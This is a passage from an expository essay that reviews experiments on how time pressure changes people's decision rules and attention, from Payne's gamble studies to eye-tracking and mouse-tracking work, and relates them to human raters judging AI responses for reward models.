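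The index itself has a problem that Ulf Böckenholt and Linda Hynan raised in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy* (1994). They examined how it behaves when people open boxes at random, and showed that it can lead to wrong conclusions about how someone searches. The reason is easy to see by counting boxes. In a table with J options and K attributes, a person with one box open has K − 1 other boxes in the same option and J − 1 others for the same attribute. If the next box is random, the index tends toward this value:

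Index for random search = (K − J) / (K + J − 2)

With two options and eight attributes, random clicking gives an expected index of 6 / 8 = .75, so someone clicking at random would look like a person who reads one option at a time. With eight options and two attributes, the expected index is −.75. For two responses, A and B, with three attributes, it is .33. Böckenholt and Hynan derived an alternative index to deal with this problem.

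Payne and colleagues presented their gambles in a four-by-four table, for which random search gives an index of zero, and used the same table with and without a time limit. The shape of the display therefore can't explain the change from −.22 to −.28, but filtration might. Suppose a hurried person ignores one of the four outcomes and opens boxes for the other three at random. That person is in effect searching a table with four options and three attributes, and the index tends toward (3 − 4) / (3 + 4 − 2) = −.20. Dropping a single attribute could move the index three times as much as the deadline did, without any change in how the person searches or decides. People with 15 seconds did concentrate more on the most likely outcome, so at least some of the small shift in the index may well be a second measure of filtration.

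An index near zero, as in the second experiment, is also hard to interpret. It could come from people who search at random, people who switch from reading by option to comparing by attribute, or a group in which half read by option and half compare by attribute. Perkovic and colleagues proposed a measure that detects longer runs of the same kind of move, so that researchers can distinguish a mixture of systematic searches from a random one.

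Even a perfect measure of search order would not reveal the decision rule. If the rater who compares A and B one attribute at a time multiplies each lead by its weight and keeps a running total, A comes out 6 points ahead, exactly as under the weighted additive rule. This rater has weighed every attribute but would still get an index of −1 if they always opened A first. Tallying also goes attribute by attribute, and in the simulation it took nearly as many steps as the weighted additive rule. So a person who searches more by attribute hasn't necessarily switched to an easier rule.

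Researchers learn more from the information people leave unopened than from what they open. Someone who never looks at the probabilities can't be using them to weight the payoffs, except by guessing, and someone who opens only one gamble's payoffs can't be comparing the payoffs of all four. A search record is therefore better at ruling out thorough rules than at identifying the simple rule a person used instead.

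### The claimed order of responses

With 25 seconds, people sped up and perhaps filtered a little (p = .067 for the share of time on the most likely outcome), but the index didn't change. Payne and colleagues compared this with the 15-second results and suggested that, as time pressure grows, people first try to work faster, then look at less information, and change their rule only when neither is enough.

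The evidence for this idea is weak, though the idea is sensible because changing rules requires a new plan, unlike working faster. The two limits applied to different groups of students, and the groups differed even without a limit. On the same gambles, with unlimited time, the index averaged −.22 in one group and zero in the other. That difference is three to four times as large as the shift attributed to the 15-second limit.

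Another reason to doubt the step from filtration to no filtration is that the share of time on the most likely outcome rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, about .03 in the first and .02 in the second. The second experiment also had fewer students, so a small effect was harder to detect. The results for speed are more persuasive, as people cut their time per opening by .18 seconds under the tighter limit and only .09 under the looser one. Researchers could test the order properly only by shortening the limit in several steps for the same people and seeing which change appears first in each person.

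### Accuracy and practice

Payne and colleagues scored accuracy as in the simulation, with 1 for always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and 0 for doing no better than picking at random. The 15-second limit lowered accuracy from .62 to .48 overall, but the drop occurred only in the first half of the session.

| Condition | First 20 choices | Last 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (16 students) | .63 | .61 |
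| 15 seconds | .33 | .63 |
| No limit (10 students) | .52 | .46 |
| 25 seconds | .32 | .58 |

After about ten hurried choices, people did as well with a limit of 15 or 25 seconds as with no limit. Payne and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn which simple rules suit the problem. The participants didn't learn this from wins and losses, because the only gamble anyone played came at the end.

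But people's search hardly changed, which suggests that they were not learning better rules. From the first half of the session to the second, the number of boxes opened in 15 seconds went from 17.0 to 16.5 and the index from −.27 to −.29, while accuracy nearly doubled. Perhaps people made better use of the same information once they were used to the clock. Memory may also have helped. Each set of gambles appeared twice, so for roughly three-quarters of the hurried choices in the second half, the student had already seen the same set without a time limit. Probably few people remembered 16 payoffs, but some may have recognized a gamble they had liked.

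Some evidence suggests that searching by attribute became more appropriate under time pressure. In the second half of the first experiment, people who searched more by option generally chose better in three of the four conditions, with correlations between .30 and .41. In the fourth condition, which had a 15-second limit and uneven probabilities, the correlation was −.20. In the simulation, attribute-based rules did better than the weighted additive and equal-weight rules under this same combination. The −.20 was not significantly different from zero (p = .08), but it was well below the correlations in the other conditions. Searching by attribute therefore probably stopped being a disadvantage in that condition, but the evidence that it became an advantage is much weaker.

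The recovery also depends on whether a good answer is possible in the time allowed. Payne and colleagues cite experiments by Zakay and Wooler in which people under time pressure were less likely to choose the option that was best by their own weights. Practice can help people decide which values to open, but it can't help much when a single check takes longer than the time limit.

### When delay lowers the payoff

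In *When time is money*, Payne, Bettman and Luce ran experiments in which delay itself had a cost. They also varied how uneven the probabilities were, how the outcomes were correlated, and whether the instructions emphasized accuracy or saving effort.

People adapted less well when features of the task called for opposite responses, as when an instruction to be accurate gave them reason to look at more information but a falling payoff gave them reason to look at less. Consistent with this conflict, people who aimed for accuracy earned less than people who aimed to save effort.

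For example, suppose a payoff shrinks by 1% of its original value every second. A careful person who takes 40 seconds to find a gamble worth $6.00 on average keeps 60% of it, or $3.60. A quick person who settles after 10 seconds for one worth $5.40 keeps 90%, or $4.86, and so earns more despite choosing a worse gamble. To earn as much, the careful person would have to finish within 19 seconds.

Careful people did worse because the experiment counted speed as part of the result, so this is not a general argument for deciding quickly.

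Some experiments make each piece of information take time to get. Sonntag, in *Search costs and adaptive consumers*, used Mouselab to study choices among products and added delays to the search. With longer delays people uncovered fewer attributes, and they ended up using less than half of the available information. Sonntag also measured how much each person valued the products, so that the choices could be judged by that person's own preferences, and concluded that people adapted rather well. This setup is closer to rating AI responses than a table that shows its information instantly, because learning about a long response takes time. But a buyer in the experiment sees the true value after the wait, whereas a rater who has spent three minutes on a proof may still be wrong about it.

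### Leaving out the other player

The clearest sign that people change what they do under time pressure comes from games. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints* (2018), Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang had people play 29 games in which the result depends on both players' choices. An invented game of this type shows why it matters what a player looks at. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

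| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 2 | 3, 6 |
| Bottom | 5, 1 | 5, 7 |

A row player can treat the other player's choice as a coin toss. Top then pays 5.5 on average and Bottom pays 5, so the player picks Top. Game theorists call this Level 1 reasoning, and it uses only four of the eight numbers. A more thorough player also looks at the column player's payoffs and notices that Right is better for the column player in both rows (6 against 2, and 7 against 1). The column player will presumably choose Right, in which case the row player gets 3 from Top and 5 from Bottom, so Bottom is the better choice. Bottom and Right together form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

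Spiliopoulos and colleagues broke each decision rule into elementary information processes and ranked the rules by how many they require, much as Payne and colleagues had done for gambles. They used a statistical model to estimate how often people used each rule under different time limits. As the limits tightened, people made more use of simpler rules, such as Level 1 and rules that aim for the largest combined payoff (12 in the example, from Bottom and Right). They used more complex rules, including the Nash equilibrium, less often.

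People under time pressure were also more likely to skip the other player's payoffs altogether, which is a form of filtration. A player who hasn't seen those payoffs can't work out the equilibrium, whatever order they opened the other boxes in, and is treating the game as a choice among gambles. The search record therefore rules out a whole class of decision rules, which it doesn't do when people only look a little longer at a gamble's most likely outcome. This makes the case for a strategy shift considerably stronger than in the 1986 experiments.

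The information that people skipped was important, since the other player's incentives are what make the situation a game. Yet the shortcut did not lead to significant payoff losses over the 29 games, though it can lead to a lower payoff in a particular game. In the example, a row player who picks Top and meets Right gets 3 instead of 5. How much people lose by ignoring something important depends on how often it would have changed their choice, so the same shortcut could have led to significant losses in a different set of games.

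## Experiments that infer the decision rule from people's choices

Researchers can sometimes identify people's decision rules from their choices, though seldom from records of what information they looked up. They give each person many problems in which the rules lead to different choices, then see which rule best predicts what that person chose.

A choice between responses A and B would only partly identify the rule, because the weighted additive and lexicographic rules both pick A, while tallying and the equal-weight rule both pick B. To distinguish the weighted additive rule from the lexicographic rule, a researcher needs a pair in which one response is narrowly ahead on the most important attribute and well behind on the others. Suppose response C scores 7 on correctness, 4 on completeness and 5 on presentation, and response D scores 6, 8 and 7. With the same weights of 5, 3 and 2, C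 gets 57 and D gets 68, so the weighted additive rule picks D, while the lexicographic rule picks C for its higher correctness score.

| Rule | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | A | D |
| Lexicographic | A | C |
| Tallying | B | D |
| Equal-weight | B | D |

Someone who picks A and D is probably weighing everything, and someone who picks A and C is probably using the lexicographic rule. Picking B and C fits none of the four rules. People make mistakes, so two choices are weak evidence, and a typical experiment therefore has dozens or hundreds of problems.

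Mistakes also make it harder to study time pressure this way. Suppose a person uses the weighted additive rule and, with plenty of time, makes the choice it predicts on 90% of pairs like C and D. Under a deadline, the person still uses that rule but makes more mistakes, and the figure falls to 70%. The share of choices that match the lexicographic rule rises from 10% to 30%, although the person never used it. A rise in these choices is therefore not enough to show that people changed rules, because they may only be making more mistakes when hurried.

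People can also change rules during an experiment, and giving each person a single label would hide this. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalyzed a stock-picking experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks. Its 24 participants paid a penny for each of up to six pieces of information and earned seven pence for a correct answer. Someone who bought all six pieces kept a penny at most, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Even so, Rieskamp estimated that people began with a slight preference for weighing all the information (.59, against .41 for take-the-best), and attributed their behavior at the end to learning. Rieskamp also warns that "selecting a strategy" is only an interpretation of a rule's good fit, since a model without separate rules might fit better.

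### Fewer attributes under tighter limits

Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage have some of the most direct evidence that time pressure changes which decision rule best fits people's behavior. Their 1999 search records pointed to a shift in strategy, and so did the choices in *Inferences under time pressure*, where a lexicographic rule fit best under high pressure and a weighted rule fit best under low pressure. But people had to uncover the information on a computerized board, so anyone who wanted to weigh all of it had to spend time opening it first.

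Hanna Oh and colleagues studied much faster choices in 2016, using pictures that people could see in full from the start. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and models how people did it. On each trial, people saw two pictures and had to pick the "treasure". The pictures varied in color, shape, contour and line orientation, and people learned from 240 practice trials how well each feature predicted the answer. People took about 700 milliseconds to respond in pilot work, so the researchers treated a limit of 2 seconds as no pressure, 750 milliseconds as moderate pressure and 500 milliseconds as intense pressure.

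Chen and colleagues worked out which of the 15 possible combinations of one or more of the four features best explained people's choices. The best combination contained all four features at 2 seconds, three at 750 milliseconds and two at 500 milliseconds, with people dropping the less informative ones. The 2016 and 2024 papers share authors and a task, so they count as one piece of evidence.

This is better evidence for filtration than for the lexicographic rule, since a person who still uses two features may well be weighing one against the other. Noise could also explain some of it. When choices become more random, a feature with only a small influence becomes hard to detect, and a model without it may fit about as well even if people still use it.

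A single feature dominated fast decisions in an experiment by Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*. Their 16 participants saw a panel of abstract symbols and had 1, 3 or 5 seconds to decide which of two classes it belonged to. Three small arrangements of symbols served as features, and people learned from feedback what each one meant:

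| Feature | Present in class 1 | Present in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 12% |
| Second | 18% | 18% |
| Third | 62% | 100% |

The second feature was useless. With 5 seconds, people used the first and third, but with 1 second they relied almost entirely on the first. In a statistical model of their fast choices, the first feature's average weight was 1.41, compared with 0.24 for the third. Lindig-León and colleagues liken this to take-the-best. A model that handles each feature separately could reproduce the pattern, but one in which a lack of time reduces the use of every feature alike couldn't. This is evidence against noise being the whole explanation.

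However, the fast choices were barely better than guesses. People were right 52% of the time with 1 second, 62% with 3 seconds and 64% with 5, when the best possible score was 80%. Someone who based every answer on the first feature alone would be right in 56% of class 1 cases and 88% of class 2 cases, or 72% overall. Ignoring the other features therefore explains at most 8 points of the 28-point gap at 1 second, and the rest must come from overlooked features, slips and guesses. People may have shifted to using one feature, but if so, they applied the simpler rule very badly.

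It also isn't clear that people kept the first feature because it was the most important. The third alone would have given them 69%, which is nearly as good. But the third feature was most informative when it was missing, because its absence meant that the panel was class 1. To be sure that something is missing, a person has to check every place where it could be. Hurried people may therefore have kept the first feature because it was quicker to use, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

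### Which rule is fast depends on the display

In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) told participants which decision rule to use and measured how well they could follow it, rather than inferring the rule from their choices. Participants compared two countries on seven invented economic statistics and said which country's economy would do better the following year. For each statistic, a country had a checkmark if it was ahead, a red cross if it was behind, or a black equals sign if the two were tied.

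In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 206 people online and trained 99 to use take-the-best and 107 to use tallying. After 72 practice problems with feedback, everyone did the problems twice more, once at their own pace and once with 2 seconds per problem. The two rules disagreed on every problem, so a person who guessed would match each rule half the time.

People who tallied followed their rule about equally well with and without the time limit, whereas people who used take-the-best did much worse under the limit. This difference between the groups was very large (F(1, 177) = 329.37, η² = .65 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet a count of elementary information processes would favor take-the-best as the easier rule here, because it never needed more than the three most important statistics, while tallying uses all seven.

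In the 2-second block, the take-the-best group didn't match the full rule significantly more often than chance (p = .229). Bobadilla-Suarez and Love also tested a shortened rule that uses only the top statistic and otherwise guesses, and the group did match that rule more often than chance (p = .006). They apparently had time to find at most one statistic. They were also slower than the tallying group. These results exclude 26 people from the take-the-best group and one from the tallying group, who had made too many errors late in practice or missed too many deadlines. Including them didn't change the conclusions, but the imbalance is a sign that take-the-best was hard to follow.

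Most of this is due to how the statistics were displayed. The seven statistics appeared in a new order on every trial, so people using take-the-best had to search for the most important one, and then for the next if the countries tied on the first. They also had to remember the ranking, because the researchers had removed the list that people used while practicing. People who tallied checkmarks could ignore the order and see almost at a glance which country had more.

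In the second experiment, the researchers gave 194 new participants the statistics in order of importance and replaced the colored marks with pairs of words such as "better" and "worse". They excluded 13 people from the tallying group and 8 from the take-the-best group. This time tallying was the slower rule, and the 2-second limit hurt it more (F(1, 171) = 135.95, η² = .44). The take-the-best group used about as many statistics with the limit as without it.

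Because the second display changed both the order and the marks, we can't tell how much each contributed. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love also acknowledge that assigning people a rule limits what we can conclude from the results about real decisions. The experiments show which rule people can carry out quickly, but people might choose a different one for themselves. They also show that the rule that uses the least information isn't always the fastest. Counting every reading as an equal step leaves out the work of finding what to read.

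AI responses are more like the first display, because the claims that could be wrong are in different places in each response. A rater who judges correctness first has to find those claims and then check them, but can see length and layout without searching.

### Weighing everything in under two seconds

In 2008, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch avoided the delays of Mouselab and information boards by showing people all the information at once. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) reports that most of their participants used a weighted average and took only about 1.5 seconds. They later found that an additional attribute could make people decide faster if it agreed with the others. That is hard to explain if people process attributes one at a time, because each new attribute should add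 steps. Glöckner and Betsch proposed that people process all the attributes automatically and in parallel.

Atun and colleagues take these results to mean that Mouselab itself caused the strategy shift in Payne and colleagues' experiments. Mouselab probably explains part of the shift, but I doubt it explains all of it.

In the picture and symbol tasks, people could see every feature but still seemed to use fewer of them when hurried, although the time limits were as short as half a second.

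In their own main experiment, Atun and colleagues had 54 people in Paris choose between pairs of job candidates rated from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes. The weight of each attribute was always displayed, and with three attributes the weights were 3, 2 and 1. People had 3, 4 or 5 seconds to choose, depending on the number of attributes. They picked the candidate with the higher weighted average 84% of the time and typically responded in 1.5 seconds.

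The researchers classified each person by the rule that matched more than half of their choices on problems where the weighted average and take-the-best disagreed. The weighted average fitted 69% of people better when there were three or four attributes, and 63% when there were five. People who used take-the-best weren't significantly faster. They did take in the other attributes, because they took longer and felt less confident when those attributes conflicted with the most important one, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the gap on the most important attribute.

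A person can also appear to weigh every attribute while using only one in each comparison. For example, a rater might pick one attribute at random each time, choosing correctness 50% of the time, completeness 30% and presentation 20%, and then choose the response that is better on it. Across many comparisons, the attributes will seem to count in proportion to their weights of 5, 3 and 2. But this rater never trades one attribute off against another, and would choose A over B only half the time.

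Atun and colleagues simulated this kind of rule and found that it produced nearly the same apparent weights as a weighted average. With three attributes, the simplest version was right only 73% of the time, which is worse than most people did. A version that skips any attribute on which the candidates are too close and samples another was right 83% of the time. Its choices were too similar to those of a weighted average to reliably tell the two rules apart from choices alone.

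The researchers therefore turned to response times. These two pairs of candidates, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, show the idea:

| Attribute | Weight | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8 against 2 | 6 against 4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 against 8 | 4 against 6 |
| Third | 1 | 2 against 6 | 2 against 2 |
| Weighted average | | 5.0 against 4.7 | 4.7 against 4.3 |

The weighted averages differ by a third of a point in both pairs, so someone who uses them should find the pairs equally hard. Someone who looks at one attribute will see a gap of at least 4 points in the first pair and at most 2 in the second, and should decide faster on the first pair. In the simulation with three attributes, the simple one-attribute rule gave a correlation of −.18 between the spread of these gaps and response time. Among people whose accuracy was low enough that they could have been using a one-attribute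 rule, the average correlation was .05. It was also close to zero with four and five attributes, and a second experiment with 63 people again found no negative correlation.

This is good evidence that many people combine several attributes in a second or two. It is weaker evidence about time pressure, because everyone had a time limit, so there was no relaxed condition to compare, and the limits were loose enough that people missed only about 1% of them. People also learned after each choice whether they had picked the candidate with the higher weighted average, which would encourage them to use that rule. Even so, in the second experiment the weighted average was the better fit for only 51% of people with three attributes and 40% with four.

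Results vary even more across the wider literature. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed experiments in which people could see all the information. The share who used a non-compensatory rule such as take-the-best ranged from 0% to 81%. Pachur suspected that the number of attributes mattered, because people can take in about four symbols at a glance but have to count when there are more. In two new experiments, people used a non-compensatory rule more often when there were more attributes. Those who tried to combine eight attributes were slow and made many errors.

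In one study in Pachur's review, airport customs officers read short written profiles of passengers and decided which passengers to search. Take-the-best described the decisions of almost two-thirds of the officers better than a compensatory rule did. Their task is more like rating AI responses than choosing from a table of numbers is, because the officers were professionals who had to interpret words.

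The effort of getting the information may matter more than the effort of combining it. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews experiments in which people chose between companies, some of them while counting how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits. Take-the-best paid slightly better in this task. It fitted the choices of 60% of people who had no digits to count, but only 26% of those who did, and the rest used compensatory rules. If weighing all the information were the hard part, counting should have made take-the-best more common. Bröder and Newell conclude that the hard part was working out which rule suited the task. Distraction did make take-the-best more common when people had to recall the information from memory.

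Atun and colleagues discuss a similar contrast between the job-candidate experiments and a 2007 experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, in which people judged from pictures which of two insects was more poisonous. Most of them relied on a single feature. They had learned from feedback how much each feature mattered and had to examine antennae, legs and bodies separately, whereas the job candidates were described with comparable numbers and explicit weights. A rater comparing two long answers has no such numbers, and so may find it hard to weigh and average their qualities as quickly as people did in the candidate experiments.

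### Noisier choices or a different rule

Time pressure could change what people want, make them apply the same preferences less consistently, or lead them to use a different decision rule. These effects are easy to confuse. Olschewski and Rieskamp tested all three together in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, with 30 seconds for each choice in one block and 2 seconds in the other. In the second, 60 people had either 30 seconds or a personal limit, averaging about 4 seconds, based on their speed in practice.

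People took the riskier gamble more often when hurried, 40% of the time instead of 36% in the first experiment and 38% instead of 34% in the second. Random choices alone could have raised both figures, so the researchers used a model that separates taste from noise:

Value of a gamble = expected payoff + β × standard deviation

P(Y preferred to X) = Φ((value of Y − value of X) / θ)

The standard deviation measures how spread out a gamble's payoffs are, and β is negative for someone who dislikes risk. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. A larger θ means less consistent choices.

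Time pressure had no clear effect on β in either experiment, but it raised θ from .15 to .32 in the first and from .26 to .36 in the second. If one gamble is better by 0.2 on the model's scale, a person with the first experiment's values and unchanged preferences picks it about 91% of the time without pressure and 73% of the time with it.

The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it in 3.3% of cases with plenty of time and in 9.7% when hurried. When the worse gamble was the safer one, they chose it in 16.8% of cases with plenty of time and in 22.5% when hurried. A change in attitude to risk can't explain these errors, and neither can a switch to comparing the gambles' worst payoffs, because that rule would normally pick the better gamble too.

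Olschewski and Rieskamp then used the model to classify people as using either this compensatory rule or one of three simple rules, which compare single payoffs in a fixed order. Under time pressure, the estimated share of people using a simple rule rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment. In the second it rose from 21% to 38%, but the evidence was too weak to rule out no change. Choices became less consistent in both experiments, even after the model allowed for a change of rule. So some people probably switched rules, but most seem to have kept weighing payoffs against risk, but less reliably.

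The estimated noise depends on which rules the researchers include, because behavior that fits none of them counts as inconsistency. The rater who picks one attribute at random for each comparison would look like a noisy user of the weighted additive rule. Olschewski and Rieskamp also assumed that each person kept one rule throughout a block, so some switching within a block would have counted as noise.

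People may instead have only one process, in which they gather evidence until they have enough, and stop earlier when hurried. Stopping after the first attribute would look like take-the-best, and Bröder and Newell judged in 2008 that the data couldn't distinguish early stopping from a switch of rules.

The difference between noise and a new rule matters to developers who train a reward model on raters' choices. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a deadline turns 40% of their choices into coin flips. A still wins 74% of the time (.6 × .9 + .4 × .5), so the developers get the same ranking but need more comparisons to be confident in it. If the deadline instead makes raters choose by presentation, and B is better presented, B wins, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

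However, some mistakes don't average out the way random ones do. A hurried rater who overlooks an error in B may prefer B even while using the same decision rule and weights as before. If this happens in more than half of the comparisons, the reward model will learn to score B higher.

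## Consumer and perception experiments on eye-catching attributes

People under time pressure might concentrate on the attribute that matters most or on the one that is easiest to see. Payne and colleagues' gambling experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the most important values were as easy to read as the rest. Visibility and importance can differ in a shop, where a bright wrapper or a central place on the shelf can draw attention to a product the shopper doesn't especially like.

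*The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands* (Nowlis, 1995) found that hurried consumers were more likely to choose higher-quality brands over lower-quality ones, and top-of-the-line models over basic ones. Consumers would choose this way if they used the lexicographic rule and cared most about quality, or if they recognized a well-known name and looked no further. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs a feature that is easy to see but unrelated to the option's quality.

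### Brightness against taste

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) used brightness as the eye-catching feature. Seven hungry people ranked 15 snacks from most to least liked, and then each made 1,050 choices between two of them. On every trial, the researchers showed one snack at full brightness and dimmed everything else on the screen to 65%. The snacks appeared for between 70 and 500 milliseconds before a pattern covered them, and people chose by moving their eyes to the left or right. Afterwards, they ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

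When people saw the snacks for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced their choices more than their own preferences did. Preference had more influence with longer exposures, although brightness still had a detectable effect at 500 milliseconds. Brightness mattered most when people liked the two snacks about equally. People still chose the brighter snack at least 40% of the time when it was up to six places below the other in their preference ranking.

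Brightness can't account for all of that 40%, because people also made mistakes when their clear favorite was the brighter snack. Even with half a second to look, they failed to choose it in nearly 10% of those trials. Milosavljevic and colleagues estimate that at the longest exposures, brightness had less effect than a one-place difference in the ranking.

In a second experiment, five people kept a running count while choosing, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Preference now clearly outweighed brightness only when they saw the snacks for 1.5 seconds. When the same five people answered by pressing a key, it did so at 1 second. To the researchers' surprise, the effect of brightness didn't shrink steadily as exposure increased in the counting experiment, so a little more time doesn't always reduce the bias.

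The experiments limited how long people could look at the options rather than setting a deadline for the decision. Someone who sees two snacks for 70 milliseconds may choose the brighter one because they failed to recognize the dimmer one, not because they decided that brightness matters more than taste. They would probably choose differently after a second look. Small numbers of participants are normal in perception research, where each person completes hundreds of trials, but they make it hard to tell how much people differ.

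### Choosing from the few options they saw

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) gave people more time but also more to look at. Forty-one students first rated 70 snacks, then made 75 choices from sets of 4, 9 or 16, with three seconds for each choice. One randomly selected choice counted, and students who had missed the deadline on it lost $3. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Relative accuracy in the table is calculated as in the gambling experiments, but from each student's own ratings.

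| Measure | 4 snacks | 9 snacks | 16 snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks looked at | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Milliseconds per look | 373 | 359 | 310 |
| Chose the best snack they had seen | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| Relative accuracy | .71 | .58 | .50 |

With 16 snacks on the screen, the students looked at only about a third of them. They chose fairly well from those, but they had little ability to steer their eyes toward the good ones. The snacks they looked at were only slightly better than average, and they didn't find better ones as the search went on.

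Position had a much larger effect on where the students looked. With nine snacks, 95% of first looks went to the middle one, and students chose it almost 60% more often than snacks elsewhere, or roughly 17% of the time, compared with 11% under an even split. Relative accuracy was .91 in the quarter of displays where a student's preferred snacks happened to be in the places that student looked at most, and .30 in the quarter where the least preferred snacks were there. The students mostly picked the best of the snacks they saw, but the layout filtered which ones they saw.

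Part of the position effect comes from the procedure. Before each set appeared, students had to look at a cross in the center of the screen for two seconds, which largely explains where they looked first. All the students also had the same three-second limit, so the experiment can't show how much smaller the effect would have been without one. In sets of four, three seconds was enough to look at every snack, and position had only a small effect on choices. More time may therefore weaken the effect, but these sets also had no middle position.

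Position may matter even less when there are only two options. In *Do you like what you see?*, researchers steered people's first look towards one of two products and found that this didn't change which one they chose. A rater comparing two AI responses will almost certainly look at both. Layout could matter more within each response, because a hurried rater may read the opening and the headings and miss an error further down.

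### The parts of a package that people skip

Packages resemble AI responses more closely than snack pictures do, since they combine text with features that people can take in at a glance. Pieters and Warlop (1998), in *Visual Attention During Brand Choice*, tracked people's eyes while they chose between brands. People under time pressure scanned faster, skipped more information and moved between items differently. They skipped the ingredient text more often and the pictures less often.

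Hurried people may have skipped the ingredients because reading them takes time, or because ingredients matter little to most shoppers. Pieters and Warlop also varied how motivated people were, which helps separate these explanations. Highly motivated people skipped the brand information less and the pictures more, whereas hurried people kept looking at the pictures. If shoppers considered the pictures especially important, the motivated ones should have kept looking at them too. This suggests that hurried people kept looking at the pictures because pictures are quick to take in. It isn't conclusive, because someone who has studied the brand information may no longer need the pictures.

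People also looked longer at the brand they eventually chose, whether or not they were short of time. This doesn't show that looking at a brand makes people choose it, because they may look longer at products they already like.

### Attributes that enter the decision late

Even when an option is in full view, people may take longer to judge some of its attributes than others. Many models of choice assume that a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over another, and decides when the total is large enough. An attribute affects the total only once the person has started to judge it. Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness*, applied this idea to food. If people register taste before health, the total first moves towards the tastier food, and someone who decides early may choose before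 health affects the total.

To find out when each attribute started to count, the researchers recorded the movements of a computer mouse. Twenty-eight hungry students rated 160 foods for taste and health and read a short text about healthy eating. They then chose between pairs of foods by moving the cursor from the bottom of the screen to a picture at the top left or top right. The researchers divided each movement into 101 equal slices of time and estimated, for each slice, how much the cursor's direction depended on the two differences:

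Direction = constant + b_taste × (taste of right − taste of left) + b_health × (health of right − health of left)

Across the group, taste's effect on the cursor became reliably positive at time slice 55, and health's at slice 67. When the researchers estimated these times for each student separately, the gap averaged about 9% of the choice time. They reported this as 195 milliseconds, although 9% of the average 1.8-second choice would be closer to 165. Taste had a lasting effect on the cursor for every student, but health never did for 32% of them.

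Students for whom health registered late also chose the healthier food less often when it was the less tasty one. Differences in timing explained between 13% and 39% of the variation in these choices, depending on the method. A serious problem is that an attribute with a small weight takes longer to show up in noisy data, even if it starts to count at the same moment as the others. The 13% figure comes from a check for this problem, in which the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). The order of taste and health is therefore better established than the claim that timing causes people to give health less weight. Students who care about health may also look for it sooner.

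Later experiments also found that taste enters food choices before health. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* puts taste at 899 milliseconds and health at 1,044. Sullivan and Scott Huettel found the same order in a study of 79 young adults, described in Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage*.

Sullivan and colleagues set no time limits, and the effect of a deadline is a prediction from the model. Responses A and B can show how it would work. A is 4 points ahead on correctness (weight 5), while B is 2 points ahead on completeness (weight 3) and 4 ahead on presentation (weight 2). Suppose the rater starts to register presentation after 5 seconds, completeness after 30 and correctness after 60. These times are invented. From then on, each attribute adds its weight multiplied by the lead to the running total every second.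 After T seconds, where T is at least 60, the total in favor of A is:

Total = 20 × (T − 60) − 6 × (T − 30) − 8 × (T − 5)

The total is negative, which favors B, until about 163 seconds. An attribute's influence depends on its weight and on how long it has been contributing, so the time limit changes how much each attribute counts:

| Time limit | Presentation | Completeness | Correctness | Choice |
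|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100% | 0% | 0% | B |
| 100 seconds | 32% | 35% | 33% | B |
| 200 seconds | 24% | 32% | 44% | A |
| 600 seconds | 21% | 31% | 48% | A |
| The rater's own weights | 20% | 30% | 50% | A |

All three attributes contribute from one minute on, but the rater keeps favoring B for more than another minute and a half because A first has to make up for B's early lead. In this model, an attribute that arrives late counts for too little even if the rater has judged it correctly. The earlier example of unequal reading times has no such delay, since an attribute gets its full weight as soon as the rater has judged it.

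The model works well for choices that take a second or two, but it may not describe how a rater judges two pages of text. A rater who discovers after a minute that B gives the wrong answer could discard the earlier impression. Sullivan and colleagues found no sign that their students made up for the delay by weighting health more heavily later, though food choices involve nothing as decisive as a wrong answer.

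### Conspicuous cues that people know are weak

Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, give some reason to doubt that raters can protect themselves from the influence of formatting just by remembering that it matters less than correctness. The "invalid" cues were less reliable than the others but still somewhat informative.

The 67 participants memorized what ten suspects in an invented murder case had been wearing. They then learned how many witnesses agreed on each item of the murderer's clothing, so they knew how much weight to give each item. In 53 comparisons, they saw the names and faces of two suspects, recalled what each had worn, and chose the more likely murderer. A separate test had shown that coats were the most noticeable items in the pictures and bags the least.

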